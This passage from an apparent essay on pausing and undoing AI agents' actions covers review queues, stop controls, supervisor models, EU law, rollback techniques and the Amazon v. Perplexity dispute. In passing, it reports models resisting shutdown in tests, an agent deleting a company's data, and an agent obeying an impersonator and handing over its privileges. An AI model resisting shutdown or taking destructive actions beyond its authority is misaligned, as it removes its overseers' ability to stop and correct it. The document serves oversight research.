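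A few planted errors reveal only large differences in catch rates. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20, or 90%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. At one planted request an hour, collecting those 20 results would take half a week of full-time work. Pooling results across a team would be faster and would reduce the temptation to punish somebody for a single miss. Such monitoring is still a form of workplace surveillance, and people may learn to perform well on the measure without reviewing real requests any better.

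Planted errors also use up capacity. For the reviewer who already receives 118 requests an hour, one more an hour would double the average wait from 30 minutes to an hour. The company would first have to add reviewers or reduce the number of requests. It should limit each reviewer's requests to the rate at which people still catch planted errors, because the speed at which they can click will always overstate how many they can review properly.

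## Can an agent be paused in time?

Pausing an agent when something looks wrong takes less work from reviewers than approving its every action, because the agent works uninterrupted until then. But the pause has to take effect before the damage is permanent. Software that holds a deletion before it starts gives the reviewer time to think. If the reviewer orders a stop once the deletion is running, it will often come too late, as it would have at PocketOS.

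### From the alert to the halt

Suppose a company's agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one. It has started two sub-agents, one to email customers whose addresses are incomplete and one to update the documentation. The agent will delete the old database when the move is finished. Partway through, some records start arriving in the wrong accounts.

Something first has to trigger the pause. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stops will work well for agents, because someone has to specify in advance which events should set off a kill switch, and agents often act in situations nobody foresaw. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on a list of bad events. It applies less when a person can order the stop, though that person still has to recognize the problem, or when the software holds every action of one kind, such as deletions.

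Gradual drift is harder to catch because no single step looks alarming. Perez cites a monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori that detected 94.7% of violations and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. If the agent makes one call every 3 seconds, that is about 11 seconds, which is enough time for software to impose a hold but not for a person to read the log.

The program also has to check who is ordering the stop. In another case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges.

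Next, the stop has to reach everything the agent has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out rules for the program that runs a model. After the program accepts a stop, it should start no tools and send the model no new requests. It should also stop the sub-agents and withdraw open approval requests, so that nobody later approves part of the abandoned work. Checking for a stop once per step adds little overhead but can let a tool call run after the stop, which checking before every call prevents. Developers should test a stop at every phase of the agent's work and repeat some tests thirty times, because a stop and a tool call that arrive almost together may not always take effect in the same order.

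Calls already under way are harder to stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in common agent software and finds that stopping such calls usually requires the running code to respond to the request. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a cancellation doesn't stop synchronous tools, which make the program wait until they finish. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets the receiver ignore a cancellation. Killing the process stops the code by force, but it can't recall a request that another company's server has already accepted.

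Withdrawing the agent's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) protects outside systems even if the agent's program fails to stop. But *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that cancelling one key isn't enough, because a service may already have accepted an instruction, and the agent may have passed permissions to sub-agents or set up triggers that will start more work later. Short-lived keys limit the exposure. If a key lasts five minutes and nobody renews it, an agent that makes a call every 3 seconds can make at most 100 more calls with it.

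An agent that resumes needs an accurate account of what happened while it was stopping. If that account lists a completed payment as never run, the agent may pay twice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore distinguishes actions that did not run from those that did not finish, though it lists truthful reporting after a stop as an open problem. An agent can also resume without starting over. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang (2026) describes a coding agent whose user changes the instructions midway. The software revokes the old run's permission to affect anything, but keeps the processed project files that the new plan also needs.

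Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop controls that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. The stop messages that Summer Yue sent from her phone did not meet this standard.

Many systems seem to lack such controls. Perez had two language models classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the main obstacle for agentic systems was a lack of technical means. For informational and economic harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, it was mostly a lack of clear legal authority to intervene.

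### One action, one agent or a whole group

The narrowest pause holds a single action. If each hold stops all the agent's other work, the company has a reason to hold fewer actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that the software trace which planned actions depend on the held one, suspend only those, and let the rest continue.

In the migration, a reviewer might hold the step that switches the company's website to the new database. Deleting the old database depends on that step, so it waits too, while the sub-agent updating the documentation keeps working. When the reviewer approves the switch, the software checks the waiting actions again before running them, because customers may have changed their details in the old database during the hold, and deleting it would now destroy the only copy of those changes.

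Tracing dependencies won't catch every connection. An email telling customers that the move is complete may not use any output from the held step, but it would still be false if the reviewer rejected the switch. The held action may also signal a wider problem. An agent that tries to delete the wrong database may have misunderstood the whole task, which makes its other branches suspect. Holding only the one action makes sense unless the doubt extends to the agent itself, when stopping the agent makes more sense.

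Stopping a group is appropriate when several agents share a fault or are working together, as OpenAI's were in July. The operator must be able to tell which agents belong to the group. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Similarly, a company that hasn't recorded which of its agents use a faulty tool would have to stop all its agents.

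### Can another model step in at the right moment?

A person can't inspect every irreversible action a fast agent takes, but another AI model might be able to. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated back office for an online retailer. Agents handled late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock, with traps such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name.

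A supervising model followed recordings of the agents' work. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was complete, the supervisor received the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or, at most once per run, replace it with another. Of the 87 runs, 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded, but the supervisor wasn't told which.

When a supervisor intervened, the researchers restored the simulation to that moment five times, each time carrying out the replacement action and letting the original agent continue. They also replayed the agent's own action five times, because an agent sometimes recovers by itself. The difference between the two success rates measures the intervention's effect.

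| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Change in success rate, failing runs | Succeeding runs in which it intervened | Change in success rate, succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 0.0 points |
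| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 0.0 points |

The interventions rescued about a third to nearly half of the failing runs. They did no overall harm to the succeeding ones, mostly because the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own and the agent still finished the task.

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, so most of the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong correction or the wrong moment. To pause an agent, a supervisor only has to be suspicious enough to call for review, not find the right correction, so the results are encouraging for pausing. But an intervention somewhere in a failing run doesn't prove that the supervisor had spotted the harmful action, since the average run had 17 points at which it could step in.

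False alarms would also matter more in practice, because 71% of the test runs were heading for failure. If only 5% of real runs were, 1,000 runs at DeepSeek's rates would produce 50 justified interventions and 114 unnecessary ones. The figure of 114 is very uncertain because the test included only 25 succeeding runs.

Four of the models also examined the same 62 failures afterwards, knowing that each run had failed and free to replace any one step. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points in hindsight, compared with 30.6 live. When live, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document or order, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as decisive. The other three models showed no clear difference between live and hindsight results. Still, a company choosing a live supervisor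 should test it live, because a model that explains failures well afterwards may be poor at preventing them.

The simulation paused during each supervisor check, so the experiment didn't measure oversight latency. Gemini and DeepSeek, the two best supervisors, also produced the most text per check. Gemini averaged 5,906 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 1,008 for Sol. If both produced 100 tokens a second, Gemini would take about a minute per check and add 17 minutes to an average run, while Sol would add about three. Holding the action during each check makes this delay safe, but the run still takes longer.

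The agents in the test were small models making unintentional mistakes in one simulated business, and one model accounted for 41 of the 62 failures. The results can't show whether a supervisor would catch an agent that was hiding its intentions.

### When stopping does the damage

An abrupt halt can itself be dangerous. Perez points out that in a chemical plant it can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Suppose the migrating agent has moved 60% of the accounts and the website can read only one database at a time. Stopping the agent then, with the website on the new database, would lock 40% of customers out. The agent's operator would do better to switch the website back to the old database first, or to let the agent finish if the remaining records are sound.

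Perez cites IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which distinguishes three kinds of stop. The first cuts the power immediately, the second brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and the third brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. The equivalents for an agent would be killing its process at once, letting it finish the current batch and then killing it, and letting it finish the batch and then wait with its access intact.

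A controlled halt takes longer than an immediate one because the agent first has to reach a safe stopping point. If the agent moves records in batches that each take four minutes, waiting for a batch to finish can add as much as four minutes to the oversight latency. Developers can shorten the wait by dividing the work into smaller batches, as long as the agent can safely stop after each one.

Whether to stop an agent mid-action or let it finish depends on whether the half-finished action is worse than the finished one. If a money transfer stops after the payment is deducted from one account but before it is credited to the other, the result is worse than a completed transfer. A partial data leak does less harm than a full one, so there is no reason to let the agent finish. Someone should make this judgement for each kind of action before the agent starts work, because an operator who has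 just seen an alarming log entry won't have time.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can intervene, or can use a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt the system "in a safe state". The "safe state" wording is helpful because it allows for cases where an instant halt would be wrong, but the Act leaves it to others to decide what counts as safe.

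Article 14's oversight duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so it doesn't require a person to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues read it as depending on the provider's risk assessment. If an action can't be undone and this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing it afterwards isn't enough, and a person must be able to intervene in real time. Many agents fall outside Article 14 because they aren't high-risk. Nannini and colleagues' list of high-risk agents includes recruitment agents that rank candidates, but not coding agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's data.

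Gardhouse and colleagues criticise Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing it is technically feasible. They also find a gap between the duties of providers and those of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers must make oversight possible, and deployers must assign competent people to it, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise, but the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to use the provider's oversight measures. Perez adds that the Act doesn't specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

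The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that the EU adopted in July postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

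Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore release an agent in November 2027 and avoid Article 14 until it changed the design significantly. Developers often replace the models inside their agents, so the exemption may not last long.

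### A restraining order for an agent

Neither the Act nor the technical proposals say much about what should happen between the alert and the review. Courts use temporary restraining orders for this interval, and an agent's pause could borrow their structure. What follows is an inference from the legal rules, and nobody seems to have tested it on agents. In the migration, such a pause would have four parts:

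- **A low threshold.** Records arriving in the wrong accounts would be enough, whatever the cause.
- **A narrow scope.** The pause would hold the switch and the deletion but let the documentation work continue.
- **A deadline for review.** A named person would have to decide within, say, ten minutes.
- **A stated default.** The order would specify what happens if the deadline passes and nobody has answered.

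The hardest part of a pause to get right is the default, which is what happens if nothing resolves it in time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause that lasts until a condition resolves, with an optional time limit after which the agent resumes. Its example is a high-impact tool call that the agent may not have authority to make. If that pause had a time limit and the software re-examining the agent's authority crashed, the call could proceed when the limit expired, unless a later check blocked it.

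A busy reviewer causes the same problem. The reviewer in the earlier queue can decide 120 requests an hour. If every request had a ten-minute limit, fewer than 1% would reach it without a decision at 90 requests an hour, but 14% would at 108 and 72% at 118, assuming the reviewer still works through the expired ones. If expired requests counted as approved, nearly three quarters of the held actions would go ahead before being reviewed at 118 requests an hour. Under that rule, an agent could also get a harmful action through by sending so many requests that the reviewer fell behind.

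If silence meant refusal, the same 72% would fail, and most would probably be legitimate. Anyone able to raise false alarms could halt the company's work. Managers would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would eventually let harmful actions through as well.

Restraining orders also expire by default, but courts hold a prompt hearing on them. A reviewer's silence is a much weaker reason to let an agent continue, because the reviewer may be asleep.

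The better default is the one whose harm would be less permanent if it turned out to be wrong. In the migration, if a second reviewer doesn't answer either, that means cancelling the deletion but letting an edit to the documentation go ahead.

Some actions can't be delayed or undone. If an agent has to send the payroll by 5 p.m. and an alert arrives at 4:50, blocking the payment leaves employees without their wages, but allowing it could send the money to the wrong accounts. The company could prepare a limited version in advance, such as paying last month's amounts to last month's accounts and holding only the changes. If it can't, it needs a second person on call before the deadline.

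## Can an agent's actions be undone?

If a stop comes too late, someone has to repair what the agent has already done. How hard that is depends on where the effects are. Suppose an agent has saved the wrong bank account number for a supplier and used it in this month's payments. Correcting the saved number rolls back the agent's internal state. Cancelling the rest of the payment run and reversing its completed steps rolls back a workflow. Recovering the money from the stranger who received it rolls back an external effect, which is impossible to do just by changing the agent's files.

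*Always-On Agents* makes this distinction in its survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Only 27 of them describe any form of rollback, none from before 2025, and even fewer describe rollback of external effects. The survey covers research on agents, so it offers little information about the refund systems that banks and shops already run. But it suggests that developers will find few ready-made designs for reversing external effects, which is the hardest case. Even a company that can reverse its payments needs a record of which stored facts each payment relied on. Otherwise, whoever discovers a wrong account number won't know which payments used it.

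### Snapshots of files and processes

A snapshot saves a system's state so that someone can restore it later. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes snapshots of an agent's files and the memory of its running programs, saving only what has changed since the last snapshot. Taking a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the time that nine system-administration tasks took, compared with 20% when each snapshot saved everything.

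A snapshot has to record every file and its permissions. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the version-control tool Git to try to undo five scripted mistakes, three times each. Two Git commands left a median of 73 differences behind, partly because they don't remove files that Git isn't tracking, and the task couldn't continue in any of the 15 trials. Adding a clean-up command removed the stray files, but three trials still failed because Git hadn't restored file permissions.

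Undoing an agent's actions also has to include restoring its record of its own work to the same earlier point. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentRewind* on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist. After each submission, the agent learned the first item it had failed. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only continue from where it was, and 87.8% when it could return to an earlier point with its files and conversation restored together and a note about what had gone wrong.

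All three parts mattered. When the software restored the conversation but not the files, the agent's history no longer matched its files, and success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding. Without the notes, success was 51.2%, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

One task shows why the choice of restore point matters. An agent repaired a software library, then ran a tool in the wrong mode and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files with valid ones. When it continued without restoring anything, it created new damaged files that didn't match the originals. Restarting from the beginning brought back the originals but discarded the repairs, and the agent didn't finish the task in any of 26 restarts. Restoring the state from just before the tool ran recovered the files and kept the repairs, and the agent then finished the task.

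These results show that rewinding helps agents finish their work, which isn't quite the same as limiting harm. The checklist also told the agent that something was wrong, and most real work has no such checklist. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents that operate computers lack both the tendency and the ability to recover on their own, so a person or a separate program will often have to start the rollback.

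### Logs that make reversal possible

A company can take snapshots only of machines it controls. To undo changes in a remote database, Planarian places a program between the agent and the database. Before each change, the program logs the old contents of the affected rows, and afterwards it logs which rows are new. To roll back, it works through the log from the newest change to the oldest, restoring old rows and deleting new ones. The program blocks any request it cannot reverse.

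In a test on 50 database tasks, Guo and colleagues' prototype added 3% to the time, including the rollback itself. They measured this by replaying recorded actions, so the test doesn't show how often the system would save anyone's data. The prototype's reversal log covers only database commands, not emails or payments.

A more basic limit is that the method works reliably only if nobody else is changing the same data. Suppose an agent enters the wrong address for a customer at 10:00, and an employee updates the phone number in the same row at 10:30. Restoring the old row at 11:00 would correct the address but erase the new phone number.

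### Holding effects until a check passes

Cordon delays an agent's effects so that there is less to undo. The agent edits a private copy of its files, while its messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. It can read its own edits and keep working as if they were final. Cordon then checks all the pending changes together and either applies the edits and releases everything in the outbox, or discards it all. In the same 15 trials in which Git failed, discarding the changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time.

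Checking the changes together can reveal a danger that isn't visible in any single tool call. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to the team's chat channel. Each step is reasonable, but the message may leak the key.

The researchers built 45 workflows with risks that emerge over several steps. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences prevented 14, noticed 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon prevented all 45. But the researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, and every workflow was dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how Cordon would handle unfamiliar risks or how often it would raise false alarms. In two sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as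 without it, which is some reassurance about false alarms.

Staging is a form of pre-authorization, because the protection comes from the check before release. If the check wrongly approves a message, the outbox can't recall it. Some actions also can't wait. For example, an agent that needs a reply to its email before it can continue has to send the email partway through the task.

### Compensating actions in reverse order

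Some jobs have to change the outside world as they go. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a pattern for such jobs, which they called a saga. A developer divides the job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and gives each step before the last a compensating action C. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating actions backwards:

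*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*

Suppose an agent is booking a trip and can't find a car at the third step. The prices are invented.

| Step | Action | Result | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for $600 | Booked | Cancel it for an $80 fee |
| 2 | Book a hotel for $400 | Booked | Cancel it free of charge |
| 3 | Rent a car | None available | None needed |

The agent cancels the hotel, then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to people with a flight booking, cancelling the flight first might change the hotel's terms before the agent could cancel the room.

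A snapshot would have restored the itinerary on the agent's computer but left both bookings in place. Staging wouldn't have worked well either, because the airline could have sold the seat while the booking waited in an outbox. The saga gets the traveller out of both bookings, but at a loss of $80, and the same fare may no longer be available.

The order of the steps affects the loss. If the flight were non-refundable and one trip in ten failed at the car booking, booking the flight first would waste an average of $60 per trip. Booking it last would avoid that loss, though the fare might rise while the agent arranged everything else.

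Cancelling everything may also be the wrong response. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats recovery as a choice of which safe state to aim for and how to reach it. The traveller might prefer to keep the flight and the hotel and take taxis. A fixed list of cancellations can't account for that, so it makes sense to ask the traveller before cancelling the bookings, provided the free cancellation period isn't about to end.

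Kang and colleagues describe two systems that adapt these ideas to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares its compensating actions when it plans the workflow. STRATUS records its actions in a stack, and a measure of severity determines whether it keeps or reverses a group of them. An automatic trigger like that can save a lot of time, but only where software can measure whether things have got worse. Software could count failed web requests, for example, but could not easily detect that an agent had invited the wrong client to a meeting.

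Compensating actions can fail too. If the hotel's cancellation page is down, the software has to keep trying and eventually alert a person, while the free cancellation period runs out.

### How a rollback can make an agent pay twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new harm if its external actions aren't also undone. Suppose an agent pays a caterer $900, then crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The payment still went through, but the agent no longer has any record of it, so it pays again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten runs restored to such a checkpoint repeated the external action, while none of the ten runs without a restoration did.

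Banks and other services often catch duplicates by comparing reference numbers, which works when a program retries with exactly the same request. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that this protection can fail with an agent because the model generates its request anew each time, so the retry may not match the original. The bank could then treat the second $900 as a separate payment.

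The remedy is to keep the record of released effects outside the state that gets restored. Cordon gives each outgoing action a fixed key and records whether it has sent that action. After a crash, it resends an action that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. It marks uncertain cases for an audit or a compensating action. For the caterer, that might mean a late payment while someone checks with the bank, which is usually better than a double payment.

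AgentRewind solves part of the problem by reading earlier results from its log instead of running the tools again, which avoids repeating any action taken before the checkpoint. If the payment came after the checkpoint, the restored conversation has no record of it, and the agent could learn that it had already paid only from the note about the abandoned attempt.

### Rollback has a deadline

A rollback that takes 4 milliseconds is still too late if nobody requests it until the following week. Rollback mainly shortens the time a correction needs to take effect, but mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer than they take to reverse.

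Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs from public collections. In the collection that supplied most of the runs, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 45-minute turn with a call every 3 seconds, a gap that long would contain about 600 calls. Most of the runs were far shorter than such a turn, so this figure is only a rough guide. In 72% of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, but agents acted on it in only seven runs. People haven't yet checked the model's annotations.

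Even a quick rollback might not have fixed most of these runs. The model classified 35 of them as fixable by restoring only the agent's own state. In 56, the problem was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have made the same mistake. This fits the AgentRewind experiment, in which agents did much worse without a note about what had failed.

Meanwhile, other people act on the wrong result. Suppose an agent mistakenly cuts the price of a $500 chair to $50, and orders arrive at 20 an hour. If someone notices after ten minutes, the shop has about three orders to deal with, but after two days it has 960. Correcting the price takes a moment in either case, but it doesn't cancel the orders. The shop has to disappoint its customers or honour the price, and the longer it waits, the more chairs it will have delivered.

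Companies also delete old backups to save money, and sometimes because they have to erase personal data. *Always-On Agents* notes that a log nobody can alter conflicts with a person's right to have their data erased, so keeping everything forever isn't a general solution. Suppose a provider keeps deleted files for 30 days, and a company checks its records every 90 days. If mistaken deletions are equally likely on any day, two thirds of them will be permanent by the time the company checks.

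A company should therefore base its recovery window on the longest it could plausibly take to discover a mistake, not the average time. If an agent deleted a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, a 48-hour window like Railway's would already have closed.

### Shared systems for undoing actions

A company can restore its own files, but it needs the bank's help to reverse a transfer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes rollback infrastructure, meaning mechanisms to void or undo agents' actions, along with interfaces for requesting this. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. The proposal would make such remedies easier to use, enable them to handle many more requests and create them where none exist.

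The infrastructure could also protect people other than the agent's user. If a message hijacked every agent that read it, the channel's administrators could withdraw it before it spread further. The infrastructure might also encourage trade. Two people could let their agents make a deal on the condition that the parties reverse it if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

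Chan and colleagues also describe drawbacks of rollback. Some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot, can't be reversed. Reviewing rollback requests could take a lot of human or AI labour. Merchants may resist because they can't predict demand if customers' agents cancel orders at widely varying rates. Easy rollback could also give developers less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents, because whoever ran the rollback system would bear the losses. Chan and colleagues suggest making rollback available only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

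Suppose a check costs a user $6 in time and lowers the chance of a $1,000 mistake from 2% to 1%. The check saves $10 on average, so it is worthwhile. If a free rollback covers the whole loss, the user gains nothing by checking. If the user bears 70% of the loss, the check saves them $7, which again exceeds its cost, but even careful users would recover only $300 when something went wrong. With a much smaller share, users would lose less, but they would have a financial reason to check only if checking cost less.

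The merchants' objection is harder to answer, because a seller who has already shipped has relied on the order. The exchanges let most of Knight Capital's accidental trades stand for a similar reason. A short, fixed cancellation period would be a reasonable compromise, since a merchant could wait for it to end before shipping anything expensive. Buyers would get their goods later, and a user who noticed a mistake after the period ended would have no automatic remedy.

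### A legal right to undo a mistake

American law already gives people a limited right to undo some automated transactions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. It calls a program that acts or responds without a person's review an "electronic agent", a term that includes an ordinary online shop's ordering software. Section 10 covers mistakes an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent.

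Suppose a shopper types 100 lamps instead of 10, and the shop's software accepts the order. The shopper can escape it if the software gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the mistake, the shopper must also meet three conditions:

- They promptly tell the shop about the error and that they didn't intend to place that order.
- They take reasonable steps to return the lamps, or to destroy them if the shop asks.
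- They haven't used the lamps or benefited from them.

The drafters' official comment justifies the rule partly by the speed of automation. Two people can often correct a mistake before either acts on it, but an automated system may already have shipped the goods. The shop can protect itself by showing a confirmation page before it accepts the order, but it can't use its terms of sale to remove the shopper's right.

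These conditions address some of the worries about shared rollback systems. A shopper who clicks past a confirmation page, waits too long or uses the lamps loses the right, so shoppers still have a reason to be careful. The seller gets prompt notice and normally gets the goods back.

The rule helps much less when someone's own AI agent makes the mistake. If a shopper asks for 10 lamps and their agent orders 100, the individual hasn't made the error, at least on a plain reading of the section. A company that uses an agent to buy supplies isn't an individual. In these cases the Act leaves the outcome to the contract and to other law, including the general law of mistake, under which a buyer who made the only mistake often has trouble getting out of the contract. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed it.

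A user could argue that the agent is only a tool, so its mistake is legally the user's own. The shop might answer that its confirmation page gave the agent a chance to correct the order. Legislators who wanted to extend the right to cover agents' mistakes would have to decide whether a page that only software reads gives the user a real chance to catch the error.

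## How reliable are interim orders, and where does the comparison with AI agents fail?

The outcome of a dispute over a shopping agent also depended on whether an agent's act counts as its user's own. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, the agent's maker, and lost it five months later.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Amazon repeatedly told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store. According to PPC Land (2026), Amazon complained that Comet sent websites the same identifier as Google's Chrome browser, so the agent looked like an ordinary customer.

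Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. It asked for a preliminary injunction the same day.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step | Days since the suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues and requests the injunction | – | 0 |
| 6 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney holds a hearing | 122 | 122 |
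| 9 March | She grants the injunction but delays it for seven days | 3 | 125 |
| 16 March | The Ninth Circuit temporarily suspends it | 7 | 132 |
| 11 June | Three appeal judges hear arguments | 87 | 219 |
| 4 August | They vacate (cancel) the injunction | 54 | 273 |
| 10 September | The court refuses to rehear the case | 37 | 310 |

The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that it was due to start on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit stayed it the day before. A second stay covered the rest of the appeal.

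Without those stays, the injunction would have bound Perplexity for 140 days, and Perplexity probably could not have recovered its losses. It had asked for a $1 billion bond, based on the value of the whole company. Chesney reasonably found that excessive, since Comet would have lost access only to the password-protected parts of one website. But she required no bond, because she had too little information to estimate the narrower loss.

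The injunction also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon customer data it had collected through the agent. If Perplexity had complied in March, the August ruling couldn't have restored the data. An order meant to preserve the situation until trial would have caused a permanent change. The stays prevented this only because Perplexity appealed the next day.

### Both courts let the merits decide the rest

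Chesney found irreparable harm mainly because Perplexity had made clear that it would continue. Perplexity feared losing its head start in AI shopping and its multimillion-dollar investment in Comet. Chesney gave this little weight because Comet could still use the rest of the web and because she thought Perplexity's conduct was probably illegal. She also put protecting computers from unauthorized access ahead of consumer choice when weighing the public interest.

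The appeal judges disagreed with her about who was using Amazon's computers. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the Ninth Circuit's opinion, Smith (2026) explained that the user accesses the store and the Assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges therefore concluded that Amazon would probably lose, and they found that the other factors favoured Perplexity. An injunction, they said, would burden Perplexity needlessly and "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

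The judges examined the evidence of harm separately and found it weak. Amazon's witnesses said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith contrasted this with an earlier case where customs officers detained goods that a company had promised to new customers, so the damage to the company's reputation was obvious. Amazon also pointed to security risks. Perplexity replied that it had since dealt with them and that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon.

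Even so, each court's view of the equities and the public interest mostly followed from its view of the merits. Bray criticises this habit, which means that one mistaken legal prediction can distort the whole analysis. A supervisor who suspects that an agent is breaking its rules could easily start to see serious harm in everything it does. One precaution would be to ask someone whether an action's effects could be repaired before telling them whether the action looks unauthorized.

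### How often are interim orders wrong?

The case isn't over, so it's too early to call the March injunction a mistake. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* stresses that the appeal judges assessed only Amazon's chance of success on the existing evidence. They left open contract claims and the possibility that other evidence would show Perplexity controlling the Assistant closely enough to count as access.

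Amazon has since pursued both. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in its amended complaint of 21 September, Amazon relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The LinkedIn dispute also came down to contract terms, and the final judgment against hiQ included $500,000 in damages, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

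To calculate an error rate for interim rulings, researchers would have to compare them with final judgments, but many cases settle before a final judgment. In others, the final ruling rests on a different claim, as in hiQ's case. Even if the two rulings usually agreed, that wouldn't prove the interim ones were accurate, because the same judge often makes both.

Lynch examines that last problem in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions* (2014). Lock-in is the tendency to stay with an earlier decision after the evidence has turned against it. Support for lock-in comes mainly from psychology experiments rather than courts. In one of the best-known experiments, by Barry Staw (1976), business students split a company's research money between two divisions. After the chosen division did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million, while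 students who learned that somebody else had chosen it gave it about $9 million.

The effect may be smaller for judges, because they have to explain their decisions and can be overruled, or larger, because they have committed themselves in public. Lynch, like Bray, would have judges ask at the interim stage only whether the case raises serious questions.

In Amazon's case, the correction came from different judges. Chesney had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close, yet she refused to suspend the injunction for the whole appeal, for much the same reasons she had granted it. Her refusal isn't evidence of bias, since nothing had changed in the meantime, but the appeal judges had no earlier ruling of their own to protect. Likewise, someone other than the person who ordered a long pause on an agent should decide whether to extend it.

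Drug patent suits allow a rough comparison between an interim stop and the final result, though no judge orders the stop. If a brand-name company sues within 45 days of learning about a generic rival's application, American law generally blocks approval of the generic for 30 months unless a court rules sooner. The Federal Trade Commission found in *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002) that the generic companies had won 73% of the cases courts had decided.

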